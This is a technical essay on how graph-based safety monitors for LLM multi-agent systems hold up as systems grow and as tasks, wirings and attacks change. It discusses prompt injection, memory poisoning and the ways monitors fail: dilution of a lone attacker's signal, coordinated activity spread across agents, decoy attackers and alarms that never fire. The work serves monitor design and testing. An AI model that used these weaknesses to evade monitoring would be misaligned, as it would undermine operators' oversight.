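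Suppose a team of eight has one attacker, and similarity is 0.9 between honest agents and 0.2 between the attacker and everyone else. The average similarity is 0.83 for an honest agent and 0.30 for the attacker, counting each agent's similarity of 1 to itself. Then suppose the operator adds nine honest teams that do other work, and honest agents in different teams have a similarity of 0.4. The averages fall to about 0.45 for honest agents and 0.21 for the attacker. The gap shrinks by more than half, and a threshold halfway between the original two averages would flag all eighty agents. An honest specialist whose work resembles nobody else's would look like the attacker. Comparing each agent with its own team would avoid this, as long as attackers don't make up most of a team.

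### Graphs that grow towards a limit

Mathematicians have a theory of when a network's outputs stay stable as graphs grow. It treats small and large graphs as samples from the same source. For dense graphs, this source is a graphon, a function $W(x,y)$ that gives the probability of a link between nodes at positions $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1.

Suppose agents with positions below 0.25 are coordinators and the rest are workers. A coordinator and a worker are linked with probability 0.8, and two workers with probability 0.1. To build a system of any size, one draws a random position for each agent and then draws the links using these probabilities. A worker has about 2 links on average in a system of eight agents and about 22 in a system of eighty.

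The usual way to compare two such graphs is the cut distance. For two graphs on the same $n$ nodes, with adjacency matrices $A$ and $B$, it starts from

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\max_{S,T}\left|\sum_{i\in S,\,j\in T}(A_{ij}-B_{ij})\right|$$

where $S$ and $T$ are any two groups of nodes. This finds the pair of groups between which the number of links differs most. The cut distance is the smallest value one can get by reordering the nodes, after copying nodes if necessary to bring both graphs to the same size. The version for agents with texts also compares their embeddings.

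Many agent systems are too sparse for this theory to be useful. A chain of eight agents has 25% of the possible links, and a chain of eighty has 2.5%. As chains, rings, trees and stars grow, this share falls towards zero, so they all approach the same graphon, the one with no links. The theory therefore treats a long chain and a large star as nearly the same graph, so it can't help much in judging a monitor that has to follow attacks through them.

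Several alternatives exist for sparse graphs. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (Keriven and Viegas, 2026) lets the link probabilities shrink as the graph grows, or allows links only between ever closer positions. In the example above, keeping workers at about 2 links each in a system of eighty would mean lowering the probability of a link to a coordinator from 0.8 to about 0.07. Some results still require the number of neighbours to grow slowly. In one result that Levin and colleagues compare with their own, it grows like the logarithm of the number of nodes. If agents keep a small, fixed number of neighbours, comparing the mix of neighbourhoods, as in the previous check, is more informative than comparing overall densities.

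### Compatibility and continuity

Levin and colleagues generalize these ideas, starting by deciding when a small system and a large one count as equivalent. One option, duplication, replaces every agent with the same number of copies, each linked to the copies of the original's neighbours. Another, zero-padding, adds blank agents. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (Levin and Chandrasekaran, 2026) associates duplication with dense graphs and zero-padding with sparse ones.

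A monitor is compatible if it gives equivalent systems the same result. If $\varphi$ turns a small system $x$ into an equivalent larger one, then

$$f(\varphi(x)) = f(x)$$

For agents' scores, this means that every copy gets the same score as the original. Continuity adds that systems which are merely close must get close results. In its strong form, there is a single number $L$ for all sizes such that

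$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\, d(x,y)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between systems, which may differ in size.

A three-agent example shows how a common design violates the first condition. The agents all write to one another, and the first receives 0.9 from the second and 0.1 from the third. The table shows the output of the first agent's aggregation step before and after two changes that bring the system to thirty agents.

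| Rule | Three agents | Ten copies of each | 27 unlinked blank agents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum divided by the number of agents | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Mean over neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The plain sum isn't compatible with duplication. Levin and colleagues fix this by dividing the sum by the number of agents in the system. They prove that a message-passing network built this way is both compatible and continuous, provided its other steps don't magnify differences without limit. But the result then depends on agents unrelated to the one the monitor is scoring. If an operator registers 27 idle agents in a system of three, the first agent's incoming signal falls by a factor of ten, although its messages are the same.

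The mean over neighbours passes both tests in the table, but it isn't continuous in the cut distance. For example, in a system of 80 agents, 78 could all read from a single honest agent or from a single compromised one. These two wirings differ in only about 2.5% of the possible channels, and this share shrinks as the system grows, but the mean that each of the 78 agents receives jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. If the sum is divided by the total number of agents instead, the result rises only from about 0.001 to 0.011.

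A mathematical guarantee based on continuity in the cut distance poses a serious problem for a security monitor, because continuity requires that no single agent affect the monitor's output much in a large system. An operator usually wants the monitor to react strongly to a single agent, since one compromised hub can mislead everyone. Levin and colleagues stress that the network has to match the task. If the right answer changes abruptly when one agent turns malicious, a network whose output can't change abruptly is a poor match. Continuity suits questions about the system as a whole, such as what share of agents is repeating a false claim.

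### What the theorems promise

If a network is continuous and the systems it runs on approach a common limit, its outputs on any two of them become similar as both grow. Levin and colleagues also bound how quickly this happens. When the links are random draws from a graphon, the expected difference between the outputs for systems of $n$ and $m$ agents is at most a constant times

$$(\ln n)^{-1/4} + (\ln m)^{-1/4}$$

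The first term is 0.83 for eight agents, and halving it would take $8^{16}$ agents, or about 280 trillion. This is only an upper limit, so the true difference may shrink much faster, but the theorem gives no useful assurance about going from eight agents to eighty. If link strengths vary smoothly instead of the links being random, the bound shrinks much faster, like $1/n + 1/m$.

A monitor's outputs can be similar across system sizes without being correct. For example, a monitor that gives every agent a score of 0.5 is compatible and continuous. Levin and colleagues found a less extreme case. They trained networks on graphs of 50 nodes to compute a weighted count of the triangles around each node, then tested them on graphs of up to 2,000 nodes. The standard message-passing network had the guarantee but performed poorly because it couldn't represent the count well enough. Keriven and Viegas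 split a network's excess error into three parts, which come from changing size, having limited training data, and using a family of networks that may not contain the right answer.

The theorems also don't show that agent systems approach a limit. An operator who goes from eight agents to eighty may add lawyers, testers and a second layer of managers, not copies of agents in the small system. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, ran into a similar problem with metanetworks, which take another neural network as input and predict its properties. They rescaled the inputs, replaced sums with means in both the aggregation and the readout, and made a further change so that the metanetwork was continuous. Performance held up on input networks as much as 42 times wider than those the metanetwork was trained on, when the input networks had themselves been trained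 with settings adjusted for width to keep wide and narrow networks alike. With ordinary settings, the changes still helped, but much less. Nobody has found an equivalent adjustment for agent systems.

Stable rules also limit what a monitor can compute. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) use a different test of stability, in which a small change to every node's input must change the output only slightly, however many nodes there are. The mean, the maximum and the sum divided by graph size all pass when the readout is a mean. A plain sum passes only if each node's number of neighbours is capped. They prove that networks with this stability can't approximate every property of graphs at all sizes, even if each node gets a random tag to distinguish it from similar ones. This holds even for graphs in which all nodes are within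 two hops of one another, so adding layers to see further doesn't remove the limit.

If the operator controls the wiring and ensures that no agent ever receives messages from more than, say, ten others, a plain sum is stable and keeps the count that a mean discards. Without a cap, combining rules is often safer than using any single one. Wittig and colleagues show that a network can use a mean and a maximum together without losing the stability that their guarantees require. The mean would then track a constant share of attackers and the maximum would track a single attacker, although the network still has to learn when to rely on each.

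### Testing the rule on recorded runs

An operator can find out how a monitor's arithmetic behaves without running a large agent system. The published description may not be enough, because Wang and colleagues write G-Safeguard's aggregation step as a general function without naming a sum or a mean. Three changes to recorded eight-agent runs will reveal most problems:

1. Copy every agent ten times, with the same texts and the corresponding links, and compare the scores of the copies with the original's. If the scores of honest agents rise towards 1, the monitor is probably using a plain sum.
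2. Add 72 blank agents with no links. Any change in the original agents' scores comes from a step that uses the whole system, such as BlindGuard's average.
3. Choose an agent that hears from one attacker, and add more and more honest senders with messages from other runs. Plot the agent's score against the number of senders. A falling curve shows dilution, and repeating the test with the attacker's messages removed shows whether honest senders alone can raise the score.

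The third change should also include a version in which attackers join at the same rate as honest senders. If the score holds steady in that version but falls with only one attacker, the monitor is suited to a constant attacker share and will tend to miss a lone attacker's influence in a large system. The attacker's own score may hardly fall in either version, because the update step uses the attacker's text without averaging it with other agents' text. The operator should therefore check the scores of attackers separately from those of the agents they influence.

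## Choosing training systems and adapting to larger ones

If these tests show that a monitor's scores drift as the system grows, its developer has to change the monitor's training data. The easiest change is to add more runs of eight-agent systems, because the tools for running and labelling them already exist. Whether this helps depends on how complicated the rule the monitor needs to learn is, and whether the same rule holds in the larger system.

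### What more small runs can achieve

*Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) calculates how quickly the error on larger graphs falls as the number of training graphs, $n$, increases. It treats the right rule as a weighted sum of patterns, such as two suspect agents writing to the same agent. Each pattern has the same weight at every size, so a network that learns the weights on small graphs can reuse them on large ones.

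If the network uses patterns with up to $k$ links, its squared error is at most roughly a constant times

$$B(k) + \frac{q(k)}{n}$$

Here $B(k)$ is the error from leaving out larger patterns, and $q(k)$ is the number of patterns whose weights the network has to estimate. For graphs, $q(k)$ grows very roughly like $k^k$, which is 256 for four links and about 820,000 for seven. A thousand examples are therefore enough for patterns of about four links, and a million for only about seven.

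If $B(k)$ shrinks like a power of $k$, such as $1/k^\tau$, the error falls only with the logarithm of the number of examples, $n$. If the error is proportional to $1/\log n$, halving it means squaring $n$, from a thousand examples to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. The exact rate for graphs is slightly slower, $(\log\log n/\log n)^\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, going from a thousand examples to a million would cut the error by only about a third.

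Training takes far fewer examples if the influence of larger patterns decays exponentially. For graphs, $B(k)$ has to shrink like $e^{-ak^\nu}$ with $\nu$ above 1. The error then falls roughly as $1/n$, so halving it takes about twice as many examples. Tahmasebi and Weber mention local graph functions as a natural case of exponential decay, so more small runs are most likely to help with questions that have a small dependency radius. They also prove that no architecture or training method can beat these rates for every rule in the class, although a particular rule may be much easier to learn.

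The theorem has less bearing on the step from eight agents to eighty than the contrast between the two rates suggests. Because the theory assumes that the rule transfers exactly, the error at every larger size equals the error at the training size. The logarithm appears because the guarantee has to hold for every possible training size, and larger graphs contain more kinds of pattern. For training graphs of a fixed size, with $d$ nodes and $r$ features per pair of nodes, the rate is

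$$n^{-\tau/(\tau + rd^2)}$$

With eight nodes, one feature and $\tau = 1$, the exponent is 1/65. Going from a thousand examples to a million would cut the error by about 10%, and halving the error would take $2^{65}$ times as many examples. With 100 features per pair, the exponent is 1/6,401. In practice, the nominally fast rate is slower than the logarithmic one.

The theory also describes a graph by numbers attached to every ordered pair of nodes. In the reference distribution these numbers are independent and Gaussian, and the theory allows other distributions under technical conditions. But the rates depend on how quickly the influence of larger patterns falls off, and nobody seems to have measured this for agent systems.

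Exact transfer is the hardest assumption to defend. A rule learned on eight agents has no weight for a pattern that involves nine, so the theory doesn't cover any danger that requires nine or more agents. Tahmasebi and Weber point out that if the rule transfers only approximately, some error remains even with unlimited data.

In experiments where the assumption held, they trained a simple model on 200 graphs of 10 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 80 nodes. The error didn't grow with graph size, but it was about a hundred to a thousand times higher when the weights of complex terms declined slowly than when they declined quickly, because the model left those terms out.

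A developer can test whether more small runs are worth collecting by training the monitor on 100, 200, 400 and 800 of them. If the monitor's error keeps falling on new small runs but not on a few large ones, it is learning something that holds only in small systems.

### Training on a range of sizes and densities

In one experiment on random graphs, Yehudai and colleagues kept the test graphs at 150 nodes and changed the sizes of the training graphs. The minimum training size was always 40 nodes, while the maximum varied from 50 to 150. The chance of a link between two nodes was 0.3 throughout. The error on the test graphs fell as the maximum training size approached 150.

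Yehudai and colleagues attribute the improvement to more familiar neighbourhood patterns, which suggests that a developer can get part of it by changing how agents are connected in the training systems instead of making those systems larger. If eighty agents are randomly linked with probability 0.2, about 95% of them have between 9 and 23 neighbours. Fully connected teams of 10 to 24 agents cover the same range. In a team of 17, for example, every agent has 16 neighbours, and the team has 272 directed channels, compared with about 1,264 in the eighty-agent system.

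The match is imperfect. In a fully connected team, a claim reaches everyone within one round, so the agents' texts will differ from those in the larger system. For a star, the developer could give the hub recorded messages from 79 agents in earlier runs and call a language model only for the hub. This would produce the unfamiliar neighbourhood with few model calls, but the senders wouldn't react to anything the hub wrote.

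The training data should also vary the fraction of agents that are attackers separately from the number of agents. If every training system has three attackers, the monitor can learn that agents in larger systems are less likely to be compromised, which may be false in the systems where the operator uses the monitor.

Including a modest number of large runs in training may be practical. G-Safeguard's 800 training samples from eight-agent systems take 6,400 agent calls per round. A mix of 400 runs with eight agents, 100 with sixteen, 20 with forty and 10 with eighty would take the same number. If all agents write to one another, however, the ten eighty-agent runs alone carry 63,200 messages per round, more than the 44,800 in all 800 eight-agent runs.

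Developers who can't run larger systems can try to train the network not to rely on size. SizeShiftReg (Buffelli, Liò and Vandin, 2022) tries to do this through regularization, which changes what the network is rewarded for during training. DISGEN (Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses altered copies of the training graphs and tries to separate information about size from information needed for the task.

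Standard penalties that keep a network's weights small are no substitute. Yehudai and colleagues show that when a network learns to count links, the weights that work at every size are generally not the smallest ones that fit the training data. Nerem and colleagues' network learned the right algorithm for shortest paths when trained with a penalty on non-zero weights, but there is no reason to expect such a penalty to work for a rule that detects compromised agents. A method that removes all information about size could also remove real evidence, such as an unusual number of agents repeating the same claim.

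### Using recordings and a few labelled runs

An operator already running a large system has recordings of it, usually without labels. Yehudai and colleagues use such data for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict something a program can compute from the data itself. They chose a task that makes the network represent the neighbourhoods found in large graphs.

For each node, a program builds a tree of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, then counts the types of node at each level. In the example of the planner, searcher, checker and writer, if, as before, only the searcher's text is suspect, the writer's tree has one clean agent at the top, the writer itself. The next level has one suspect agent, the searcher, and one clean agent, the checker. The level below has two clean agents, because the searcher and the checker both receive text from the planner, which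 is therefore counted twice. The network first learns to predict these counts on both small and large graphs, then learns the main task from the labelled small graphs.

Yehudai and colleagues tested this on their seven datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. The table gives average accuracy on the largest graphs. "Before" means the network learned the extra task first, and "alongside" means it learned both tasks together.

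| Extra task | Before | Alongside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Counts in each node's tree | 67.5% | 63.6% |
| Reconstructing the graph's links | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Telling versions of one graph from other graphs | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Telling lightly altered nodes from heavily altered ones | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Filling in hidden node features | 57.1% | 59.2% |

The four-point gain closes more than half of the gap to the 70.0% accuracy on small graphs. But it depends on the order of training and the choice of extra task, since all the other extra tasks lowered the average. So developers should always compare the adapted monitor with the original.

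The change in class proportions also makes the result harder to interpret. The largest gain, from 76.0% to 84.7%, was on Proteins, where one class dominates the large graphs. Always predicting the more common class among each dataset's large graphs would give an average accuracy of about 73% across the seven datasets, higher than that of any method in the table. The networks had no information about which class was more common among the large graphs, but some of the gain could have come from predicting that class more often.

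To use the method on a monitor, a developer would have to sort text embeddings into a limited number of groups and follow only incoming messages. Since most recordings show honest agents, the main benefit would probably be fewer false alarms.

Yehudai and colleagues also added one, five or ten labelled large graphs to the training data. Average accuracy rose as they added more. Learning the tree counts first helped further with up to five labelled graphs, but made little difference with ten. On random graphs, a single labelled large graph improved performance significantly.

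Planted attacks can help train monitors because they come with labels. One run with eighty agents provides eighty labelled agents, including any hubs and crowded neighbourhoods that the small systems lacked. However, labels from the same run are not independent evidence, and a monitor trained on one attack may learn to recognise the wording of that attack.

### Training a small controller on intermediate sizes

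Wang, Luo and Wang's looped network repeats one layer as many times as a larger graph requires. To adapt it, they propose Loop-Freeze-Steer. The developer first trains the whole network on small graphs, then freezes the repeated layer and the step that encodes the inputs. A small controller adjusts every node's vector between repeats, using information such as the graph's size and the number of repeats so far. The developer then trains only this controller and the final scoring step, using labelled graphs of intermediate size.

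Whether adaptation helps on the largest graphs depends on three quantities. Let $\text{Gap}$ be the most that adaptation could reduce the error at the intermediate size, $m$ the number of labelled graphs and $p$ a measure of how flexible the adapted part is. Let $\Delta$ be the part of the improvement that disappears between the intermediate size and the final one. Adaptation is sure to reduce the expected error if

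$$\text{Gap} > 2C\sqrt{p/m} + \Delta$$

where $C$ is a constant. A small controller lowers $p$, so it needs fewer labelled graphs, but it may also lower the gap because it can correct less. No number of intermediate graphs will compensate for a large $\Delta$.

Wang, Luo and Wang tested the method on chip placement, where a network predicts the positions of a circuit's components, called cells. They trained the network on artificial circuits of up to 500 cells, adapted it on circuits of 500 to 1,000 cells and tested it on circuits of up to 2,800. They also adapted and tested it on real circuits. The table gives the root-mean-square error in position.

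| Method | Parameters trained in adaptation | 400–600 cells | 2,400–2,800 cells | Real circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, whole network adapted | 5.85 million | 1.48 | 7.54 | 6.78 |
| Looped, whole network adapted | 5.85 million | 1.11 | 5.30 | 6.01 |
| Loop-Freeze-Steer | 0.17 million | 1.27 | 5.61 | 6.24 |

Loop-Freeze-Steer trained 2.9% as many parameters as full adaptation of the looped network. Wang, Luo and Wang describe its error as within 4% of full adaptation's, which is true for the real circuits, but its error was 6% to 14% higher on the artificial ones. Both looped methods had much smaller errors than the fixed-depth network, though all three had much larger errors on the largest circuits than on the smallest.

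Training fewer parameters saves little money for a monitor, because the network is tiny compared with the language models that generate its data. Loop-Freeze-Steer is more attractive when labelled runs are scarce or unrepresentative. In experiments on artificial diffusion tasks, it regained an accuracy advantage over full adaptation when there were few adaptation graphs. When Wang, Luo and Wang deliberately adapted the networks on graphs with the wrong structure, full adaptation had up to 2.4 times the error of Loop-Freeze-Steer. But with good step-by-step training data, full adaptation did better at every setting.

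The chip experiment also covers a smaller jump in system size than many operators would want to make. A monitor trained on systems of 8 agents would, in the same proportions, adapt on systems of up to 16 and then run on systems of up to 45. Using it on 80 agents with similar confidence would require adaptation runs with about 30.

### Cutting the large system into small samples

An operator could leave the monitor unchanged and show it eight agents at a time. Levin and Chandrasekaran work out when a random sample can stand in for a large graph. The network has to give similar outputs for graphs whose random samples look alike, and the sampling method has to suit the graph.

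Drawing nodes at random and keeping the links between them suits dense graphs. For sparse graphs, Levin and Chandrasekaran instead draw links in proportion to their weight. The error of this second method shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ for samples of size $k$. The general error bound for drawing nodes shrinks far more slowly, but it improves to $1/\sqrt{k}$ if the answer depends only on how often certain small patterns occur. These results apply to single verdicts on a whole system. One sample of eight can give only a rough answer, because $1/\sqrt{8}$ is about 0.35.

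The following table shows what happens when an operator draws eight agents at random from eighty. In the random wiring, each possible link exists with probability 0.2.

| Wiring | Average neighbours in the sample | Average neighbours in a real system of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent writes to every other | 7 | 7 |
| Random | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chain | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| Star | 0.18 | 1.75 |

For the two dense wirings, sampling restores the number of neighbours found in the monitor's training data. This removes a serious problem in the random wiring, where nearly every neighbourhood in the full system did not appear in that data. Samples from the chain contain less than one link on average, and nine in ten samples from the star miss the hub and so contain no links.

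An operator could build a sample by following links outward from an agent instead of drawing agents independently. But if the sample includes everything within the monitor's reach, a monitor that uses only local information gives the agent the same score as it would in the full system. A smaller sample can change the score only by leaving out some senders, whose messages may contain the evidence.

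Eight agents taken from a system of eighty also differ from eight agents working alone, because their texts contain claims from agents outside the sample. If an honest agent repeats an outsider's false claim and no one else in the sample has made it, the honest agent looks like the source. A developer can measure this effect by splitting labelled sixteen-agent runs into groups of eight and comparing the monitor's errors on these groups with its errors on ordinary eight-agent runs.

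Random sampling can easily miss coordination among several agents. A given pair of colluding agents appears together in about one in 113 random samples of eight agents, and a given group of three in about one in 1,467. Scoring that many samples takes little compute, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

Activity spread over many agents is even harder to detect. Suppose twenty of the eighty agents each send a small payment to the same account. A sample of eight contains two of them on average, and only about 2% of samples contain five or more. Two small payments may look ordinary, and averaging the monitor's scores over many samples won't reveal the coordination if no single sample looks suspicious. Simple code that adds up the payments to each account would find the pattern in a system of any size.

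*Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* shows a similar limit for samples taken by following random links outward from random nodes. A fixed number of such samples is enough to estimate the density of triangles in a graph of any size, but not to estimate the number of nodes or the largest number of neighbours any node has, or to determine whether the graph is connected. Adding a few links at random hardly changes the result, but an adversary can change it more easily if the graph has a hub. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to monitor a system in which one coordinator can mislead everyone.

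Even when sampling works, using the whole graph can work better. Tahmasebi and Weber trained two models on 10-node graphs to estimate triangle density and tested them on graphs of up to 200 nodes. One model used normalized statistics of the whole graph. The other could handle only ten nodes, so they averaged its answers over random samples of ten. The sampling model's error fell as the graphs grew but was always higher than the whole-graph model's.

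### Learning from one large system

Some operators have only one large system and no similar ones to learn from. Keriven and Viegas ask when a single large graph contains enough information to train a network that works on new graphs. Their main model works like a graphon, except that a node's hidden position also determines its features and label. For dense graphs and two common kinds of GNN, the error from having limited data shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, where $n$ is now the number of nodes, so a graph of $n$ nodes is almost as useful as $n$ independent examples.

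Compromise in an agent system doesn't fit this model well. Keriven and Viegas assume that nodes' labels are independent once their positions are known, but a compromised agent can compromise the agents it writes to, so eighty agents compromised in one cascade may be closer to one independent example than to eighty. The guarantees also weaken in sparse graphs, and Keriven and Viegas leave graphs with a few very large hubs to future work.

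A developer with a single large system can make better use of it by running it on many different tasks, with attacks in different places. The developer should then split the data into training and test sets by run. If agents from the same run appear in both sets, the monitor can score well by recognizing that run's false claim.

Keriven and Viegas also assume that every node has a label, but an investigator may have time to check only 20 of the 80 agents after an incident. A network could use those 20 labels to predict the missing labels in the same graph, which is called transductive learning. The predictions could help the investigator decide which of the other 60 agents to check, but success there doesn't show that the monitor will work on the next incident. The investigator should choose some of the 20 agents at random. If the investigator checks only agents that the monitor has already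 flagged, the attackers it misses will never enter the training data.

Keriven and Viegas show that if a node's features fully reveal its hidden position, the best predictor ignores the links. A developer should therefore train a text-only classifier on the same runs and compare it with the graph monitor. If the classifier does as well, it is the safer choice for a larger system, because the number of senders can't distort its scores.

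### Spending a limited budget

If I could afford only a few dozen extra runs, I would buy full-size runs with planted attacks before any more eight-agent runs. The developer should set aside at least half of the large runs to test whether the adaptation worked.

If full-size runs are too expensive, the next best option is to train on systems of sixteen to forty agents, connected so that each agent has as many neighbours as in the large system. The developer can retrain the whole monitor if there are plenty of representative runs, but with only a few it is safer to freeze most of the monitor and train a small part.

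An operator who has recordings but can't afford to have them labeled can try self-supervised training. They can also split the system into samples if its agents are densely connected and the danger doesn't depend on coordination. Without access to the large system, it is worth trying to change the density of connections in the small systems and to discourage the monitor from relying on size, but neither provides enough evidence to approve a monitor for eighty agents.

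A developer with a large budget can train the monitor on many full-size runs. The monitor then doesn't have to generalize from small systems to large ones, but its reliability still depends on how closely those runs resemble the system in use.

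## Checking for changes of wiring, task, attack and underlying model

An operator who goes from eight agents to eighty usually changes more than the number of agents. The larger system may do different work, run on a cheaper language model, connect its agents differently and face different attacks. Any of these changes can make a monitor unreliable, even one that copes well with size. *PropGuard* argues that graph-based defences generally have this weakness because they depend too much on particular tasks and wirings.

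The most detailed evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran separate experiments on new tasks, wirings, team sizes and language models. They retrained the monitor after the change in some experiments but not others. Only the experiments without retraining measure whether a monitor still works after the change.

### New tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a G-Safeguard detector by its published recipe, on attacks that hide malicious instructions in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.999 on other runs of that kind, but 0.51 on Agent-SafetyBench, where the unsafe behaviour is organic. When they trained the same architecture on 1,600 Agent-SafetyBench runs, the AUROC on 400 others rose to 0.70. The table gives the results on all five of their test sets.

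| Test set | Trained on tool attacks | Retrained on the same kind of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| R-Judge (records of agents' runs, labelled by people) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| AgentDojo (instructions injected through tools, checked by programs) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Planted memory attacks, common-sense questions | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Planted memory attacks, PoisonRAG questions | 0.29 | 0.92 |

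Yu and colleagues conclude that the problem is distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data in use), not the architecture. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't identify which difference lowered the detector's accuracy. Between the tool attacks and Agent-SafetyBench, the tasks changed, the unsafe behaviour went from planted to organic, and the number of agents fell from eight to four. The number of agents was probably not the main cause. When they ran Agent-SafetyBench with three to eight agents, the original detector always scored between 0.49 and 0.57, so returning to the eight agents it was trained on didn't restore its accuracy.

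Detectors trained on one kind of data performed poorly on another. Yu and colleagues trained each specialist detector on one of four datasets (tool attacks, Agent-SafetyBench, R-Judge or AgentDojo) and tested it on the other three. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 for every pair of training and test datasets.

The obvious remedy is to train on runs from the new system. But those runs contain private prompts and documents, and a single operator may see too few attacks to learn from. FGLGuard, the monitor that Yu and colleagues built, lets several operators train together without sharing their runs. Each operator trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. To keep the copies from drifting apart, operator $k$ minimizes

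$$L_k(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^{(r)} \rVert^2$$

where $L_k$ is the error on its own runs, $\theta^{(r)}$ is the shared set of weights at the start of round $r$, and $\mu$ is 0.01. If the operators do different kinds of work, the server gives each kind equal weight, however much data it has.

With four operators, the method reached an AUROC of 0.73 on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 0.67 for operators training alone. It performed worse when the operators' data differed sharply. In the most extreme test, where half the operators had no unsafe runs, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.51 for operators training alone.

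A single FGLGuard detector trained on all four kinds of data scored 0.67 on Agent-SafetyBench, 0.80 on R-Judge and 0.59 on AgentDojo. Detectors trained only on the kind they were tested on scored 0.73, 0.90 and 0.68 respectively. The mixed detector was trained on fewer runs of each kind (250 from Agent-SafetyBench instead of 1,600), so its lower scores may come from scarce data rather than from mixing.

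In live use, a monitor facing an unfamiliar task may never raise an alarm. On AgentDojo, FGLGuard trained on the right kind of data cut the attack success rate from 40.1% to 23.0%. A version trained on other kinds barely changed the rate, because calibration had raised its alarm threshold to 1.0. No score reached that threshold, so an operator who only counted alarms would have thought the system was safe.

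### Attacks that were not in the training data

A supervised monitor can also fail when only the attack changes. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, using common-sense questions. The table compares G-Safeguard's AUROC with BlindGuard's. BlindGuard trains only on normal runs, so every real attack is new to it.

| Wiring | G-Safeguard, trained on memory attacks | G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
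|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

G-Safeguard went from well ahead of BlindGuard to well behind it. This reversal is less clear from the attack success rates, which were 19.0% with G-Safeguard and 9.0% with BlindGuard in the chain, but 13.3% with both in the random wiring.

The loss can be larger for other pairs of attacks. The detector that Yu and colleagues trained on tool attacks had AUROCs of 0.33 and 0.29 on memory attacks, so it usually ranked attackers below honest agents. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the monitor has learned a cue that is associated with honest agents in the new data. Reversing the scores would help it detect memory attacks but make it fail on the attacks it already catches.

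Miao and colleagues also tried attackers that adapt to the monitor. In one test, they gave the attackers the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending a wrong one, so that their messages would resemble those of honest agents. BlindGuard's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.84, about the same as against ordinary prompt injection. In another test, one attacker wrote irrelevant text to draw the monitor's attention while the others stayed subtle. Attack success in the random wiring was 30.8% with no defence, 19.7% with G-Safeguard and 17.6% with BlindGuard. These results are encouraging for BlindGuard, but an attacker who could query the monitor repeatedly might find a better disguise.

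### Agents that go wrong together

BlindGuard does well on new attacks because it looks for any agent that differs from the rest. XG-Guard, introduced in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, works similarly. It averages all the agents' messages to get the theme of the conversation, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme, both for whole messages and for single words. During training, it learns to match agents to the theme of their own conversation rather than another's. The method assumes that most agents are honest, since otherwise the average would mostly reflect the attackers' messages.

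That assumption held in the paper's own experiments, which used planted attackers in four wirings and where XG-Guard's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.996. Yu and colleagues then tested both monitors on planted attacks and on unsafe behaviour they class as organic.

| Test set | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Planted memory attacks, common-sense questions | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.46 | 0.49 |
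| R-Judge | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| AgentDojo | 0.58 | 0.37 |

They attribute this to agents drifting together in an organic failure, so that none of them stands out. If seven of eight agents agreed to delete a customer's records and the eighth objected, BlindGuard would flag the objector because it differs from the rest, and would cut off the only agent trying to prevent the harm.

Part of the poor result may come from how Yu and colleagues scored the monitors. In the planted tests, a monitor had to pick out the attackers among the agents. In the organic tests, it had to distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones, which is harder for BlindGuard and XG-Guard because they score agents only relative to others in the same run. An operator still needs to know whether a run is unsafe, so the weakness is real even if it arises only partly because the agents drift together.

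The AgentDojo figures are also uncertain. The test set has only 47 runs, 18 of them unsafe, so a monitor guessing at random would often score 0.1 above or below 0.5. R-Judge has 113 test runs, and the gap between XG-Guard and BlindGuard there is too large to be chance. The text of an R-Judge run often describes what went wrong, which may suit XG-Guard's attention to single words. The Agent-SafetyBench results are the most reliable, and they don't depend on one wiring, since both monitors scored between 0.44 and 0.52 in chains, trees and stars.

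### New wirings

To test changes of wiring, Yu and colleagues reran the 2,000 Agent-SafetyBench tasks on four-agent systems under each of four wirings and trained an FGLGuard detector for each wiring. The table gives the AUROC on 400 tasks that were not in the training data. The last row is for the G-Safeguard detector trained on tool attacks.

| Trained on | Tested on random | Tested on chain | Tested on tree | Tested on star |
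|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.704 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Chain | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Tree | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Star | 0.569 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tool attacks | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.557 |

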